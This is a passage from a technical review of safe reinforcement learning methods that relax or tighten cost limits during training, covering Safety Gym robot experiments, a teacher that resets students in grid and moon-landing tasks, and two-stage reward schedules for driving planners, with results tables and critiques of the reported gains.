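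The second term may be large. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it adds 1,400 × ε_b per episode, so an ε_b of 0.1 adds 140, which is more than the loosest limit in the example. The formula therefore gives a reliable budget only if the updates hardly change the cost. It also assumes that every update satisfies CPO's conditions exactly, but in practice CPO often exceeds its limits.

### The car robot

The main experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The car robot, which turns by driving its two wheels at different speeds, had to push a box into a marked area, reach a goal or press the right button. At each step, the cost was 1 if the robot was in a hazardous area, touched a forbidden object or pressed the wrong button, and 0 otherwise. Shperberg and colleagues chose level 2, the version with the most hazards, where they expected strict limits to hinder exploration.

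Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with the strict limit in force for the last 5 per cent. Each experiment used five random seeds. The table shows how much the return improved over the same algorithm trained under the strict limit throughout. The ranges cover the three tasks.

| Schedule | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
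| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% |

Every schedule increased the return in every task, and the dynamic schedule increased it the most each time. The schedules also increased the cost during training. Among the fixed schedules, the exponential one added the least cost and the cosine one the most, as expected from their average limits. The dynamic schedule added about as much as the linear one.

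PPO-Lagrangian met the final cost limit with and without a schedule. CPO often exceeded it, and adding a schedule did not fix this: the scheduled versions exceeded the limit by similar amounts. None of these CPO policies would be acceptable in use, even though the scheduled versions improved on plain CPO.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because Shperberg and colleagues plot the returns without listing their values. A gain of 900 per cent could mean that the return rose from 0.1 to 1 or from 2 to 20. PPO-Lagrangian kept to the cost limit, so it may have earned very little in these crowded tasks, and such a low baseline would inflate any percentage gain.

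Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) report in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* that, at the easier level 1, their method raised a car robot's return in the button task from 1.09 to 1.93 (77 per cent) but lowered it in the goal task from 27.46 to 23.97 (13 per cent). In points, the loss is about four times the gain, so averaging the two percentages would misleadingly suggest a large improvement. The gain is also close to the standard deviation of the results, which was 0.64 with the method and 0.83 without it.

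### Starting strict to reduce training cost

That method, Simmer, instead raises its cost limit from 10 to the target of 25 in steps of 5, because Sootla and colleagues noticed that lower limits usually caused smaller bursts of cost early in training. Simmer also gives the agent a measure of its remaining budget, much like the risk budgets for probabilistic shields.

They compared Simmer with a Lagrangian method that had a constant limit of 25 and used a PID controller to adjust the penalty:

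| Car robot task | Final return: constant limit | Final return: Simmer | Training cost per 100 steps: constant limit | Training cost per 100 steps: Simmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.46 | 23.97 | 2.55 | 1.78 |
| Button | 1.09 | 1.93 | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Push | 6.74 | 8.01 | 2.01 | 1.44 |

Simmer reduced the cost incurred during training by almost 30 per cent in each task, which is roughly the reduction expected from its lower limits. Over a 1,000-step episode, a fixed limit of 25 allows a cost of 2.5 per 100 steps. Four equal phases with limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 allow an average of 1.75, which is 30 per cent less. In the goal and button tasks, the agents' costs were slightly above these allowances with both the fixed and the phased limits, so the lower average limit led to a lower total.

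The effect on the final return was mixed. With a second, simpler robot, Simmer's return was slightly lower in all three tasks. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Simmer needs more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. The comparison also changes the schedule and the information about the remaining budget at the same time.

They developed two ways of adjusting the limit automatically. One uses a controller that follows a planned schedule but corrects it when costs get too high. The other learns when to move the limit up or down a step, with rewards for raising it when the agent is well within the limit and for lowering it when the agent exceeds it. In a pendulum swing-up task, both reduced the number of episodes that broke the constraint, although neither prevented an initial burst of violations.

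The results of Simmer and CLiC do not show whether loosening or tightening the limits during training produces the better policy, because their tasks differed in difficulty and their baselines were different algorithms.

### A short lax phase

A lax start need not last for most of training. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, relax the limit only while the agent's cost predictions are still poor. Their agent learns from rewards multiplied by a weight that depends on the expected total cost of the episode, C:

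$$f=\frac{b^{d}}{b^{d}-1}\big(1-b^{\,C-d}\big)$$

With b = 3 and a limit d of 25, the weight is close to 1 for most values of C below the limit, drops to 0.67 at 24 and 0 at 25, and falls to −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. An agent that expects to exceed the limit therefore loses points for making progress.

The total C is the cost so far plus a safety critic's prediction of the cost still to come. Suppose the agent has incurred a cost of 5 and will incur another 15, but an untrained critic predicts 22. C is then 27 instead of 20, so a reward of 1 becomes −8, and the agent learns to avoid a harmless action. With a limit of 50, the same mistake would make almost no difference.

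Zhang and Guo therefore start with a higher limit and lower it in a straight line:

$$d'=\Big(\eta-(\eta-1)\frac{\min(e_{\max},e)}{e_{\max}}\Big)d$$

Here e is the current epoch, or round of training. The experiment uses η = 2, e_max = 50 and d = 25, so the limit starts at 50, falls to 37.5 after 25 epochs and stays at 25 from epoch 50. With 30,000 steps per epoch, the lax phase lasts for the first 1.5 million of the 10 million steps.

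To test the schedule, they trained the simpler robot with a constant limit of 25 and left everything else the same. Its reward was much lower than with the schedule early in training on the easier goal task, and on the harder one it was clearly lower and varied more between runs. This supports the view that strict limits do the most harm in crowded environments, though each result is an average of only three runs.

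Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, tighten the cost limit from 28 to 18 in a single step. They first train a policy with PPO-Lagrangian under the looser limit. They then sort the agent's episodes into good ones, which have a high return and a cost of at most 18, and bad ones, which have a low return or a higher cost. The agent learns to imitate the good episodes and avoid the bad ones, and they add new episodes to both groups as it improves.

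Starting with a loose limit helps because some episodes in that phase already meet the strict limit of 18. If episode costs are normally distributed with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 10, about 16 per cent of episodes do so. The agent can learn from these episodes how to earn a high reward at a low cost, which it might never discover if trained under the strict limit from the start.

In six Safety Gym tasks with six random seeds each, the method had the highest return of the algorithms that met the limit. Those comparisons do not separate the benefit of starting with a loose limit from the benefit of imitation. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the agent rarely produces an episode within the limit. In the second river grid, for example, an agent that always waded across would have no good episodes to imitate.

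### A teacher that rescues the student

All these methods let the agent break the final limit during training, though Simmer is meant to make this happen less often. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) keep the limit fixed and use a teacher that moves the agent to a safe state whenever it gets too close to danger. They compare this to training wheels on a bicycle. Like Peng and colleagues, they also limit how much help the agent can get.

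If every path to a dangerous state passes through a state where the teacher steps in, the student cannot fail during training. The teacher must be able to carry out the rescue, but it does not need to be able to do the task.

In Frozen Lake, a grid world with dangerous tiles, a soft reset puts the student back where it was one step earlier, and a hard reset sends it back to the start. The teacher tried different sequences of resets on 30 students and looked for the one that produced the best final policy. New students then trained under each plan:

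| Teacher | Success without the teacher afterwards | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 3,076 |
| Soft resets, one tile from danger | 85% | 0 |
| Soft resets, two tiles from danger | 83% | 0 |
| Hard resets | 0% | 0 |
| Best sequence found | 96% | 0 |

Students never explored far enough to reach the goal when they had only hard resets. With only soft resets, they learned to reach it but got used to mistakes having few consequences. The best sequence started with soft resets and then switched to hard ones. Like CLiC, it became stricter once the student knew where the reward was, but it kept the student safe throughout.

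In a simulated moon landing, the rescues did not prevent every failure, but students failed an average of only 1.7 times during training, compared with 1,251 times without a teacher. Both groups were about equally successful afterwards (89.2 per cent with a teacher, 88.5 per cent without). The same teaching plan also worked for students with noisy sensors, which failed 2.6 times during training instead of 1,696.

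Such a teacher is harder to provide for a real car. A simulator can move a car back one step, but on a road the teacher would need a controller that can always steer or brake out of danger in time. Turchetta and colleagues cite self-driving as a motivation but did not test it.

### A test on driving benchmarks

None of the experiments above involved road traffic. Safety Gym's car robot moves around an open area with no lanes, traffic rules or other drivers. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on driving, but changed the reward instead of a cost limit.

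Training started with planners that had already learned to imitate human driving and tended to be cautious. In the first stage, the reward was the overall score from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. This score also covers safety, but progress along the route makes up 5/12 of its weighted part and is the easiest component to improve. In the second stage, a trajectory that collided or left the drivable area earned no planning reward. Other trajectories earned points for safety and for ending close to the human driver's endpoint.

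A preliminary test with one planner, AutoDrive-P³, showed why both stages were needed. With only the first reward, the car soon drove faster but collided and left the road more often, and the overall score fell below its starting value. With only the second reward, the car stayed safe, but its progress improved slowly.

The researchers then compared their two-stage plan with the original training of two planners. AutoDrive-P³ had started with strict safety constraints and gradually relaxed them, while ReCogDrive had used a mixed reward throughout. Higher scores are better:

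| Planner and training | Overall | Progress | No collisions | On drivable area | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDrive-P³, strict first | 90.2 | 83.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 10 |
| AutoDrive-P³, progress first | 91.8 | 88.9 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 5 |
| ReCogDrive, mixed reward | 90.6 | 86.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 10 |
| ReCogDrive, progress first | 91.0 | 85.9 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 6 |

For AutoDrive-P³, putting progress first gave a better overall score in half the training time, but the car drove slightly less safely. The improvement came from progress, which rose by 5.2 points, adding at most 2.2 points to the overall score. With ReCogDrive, the same plan improved safety and slightly reduced progress. Its original training had favoured progress, so there was more unsafe driving for the strict second stage to correct.

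The second stage also penalises the planner for moving too far from the policy it learned in the first. This preserves the faster driving, but it could cause the same problem as in the second river grid if the safe behaviour differs greatly from the fast one. Ye and colleagues hope their approach can extend beyond driving, but they tested it only on driving benchmarks, without a real car.
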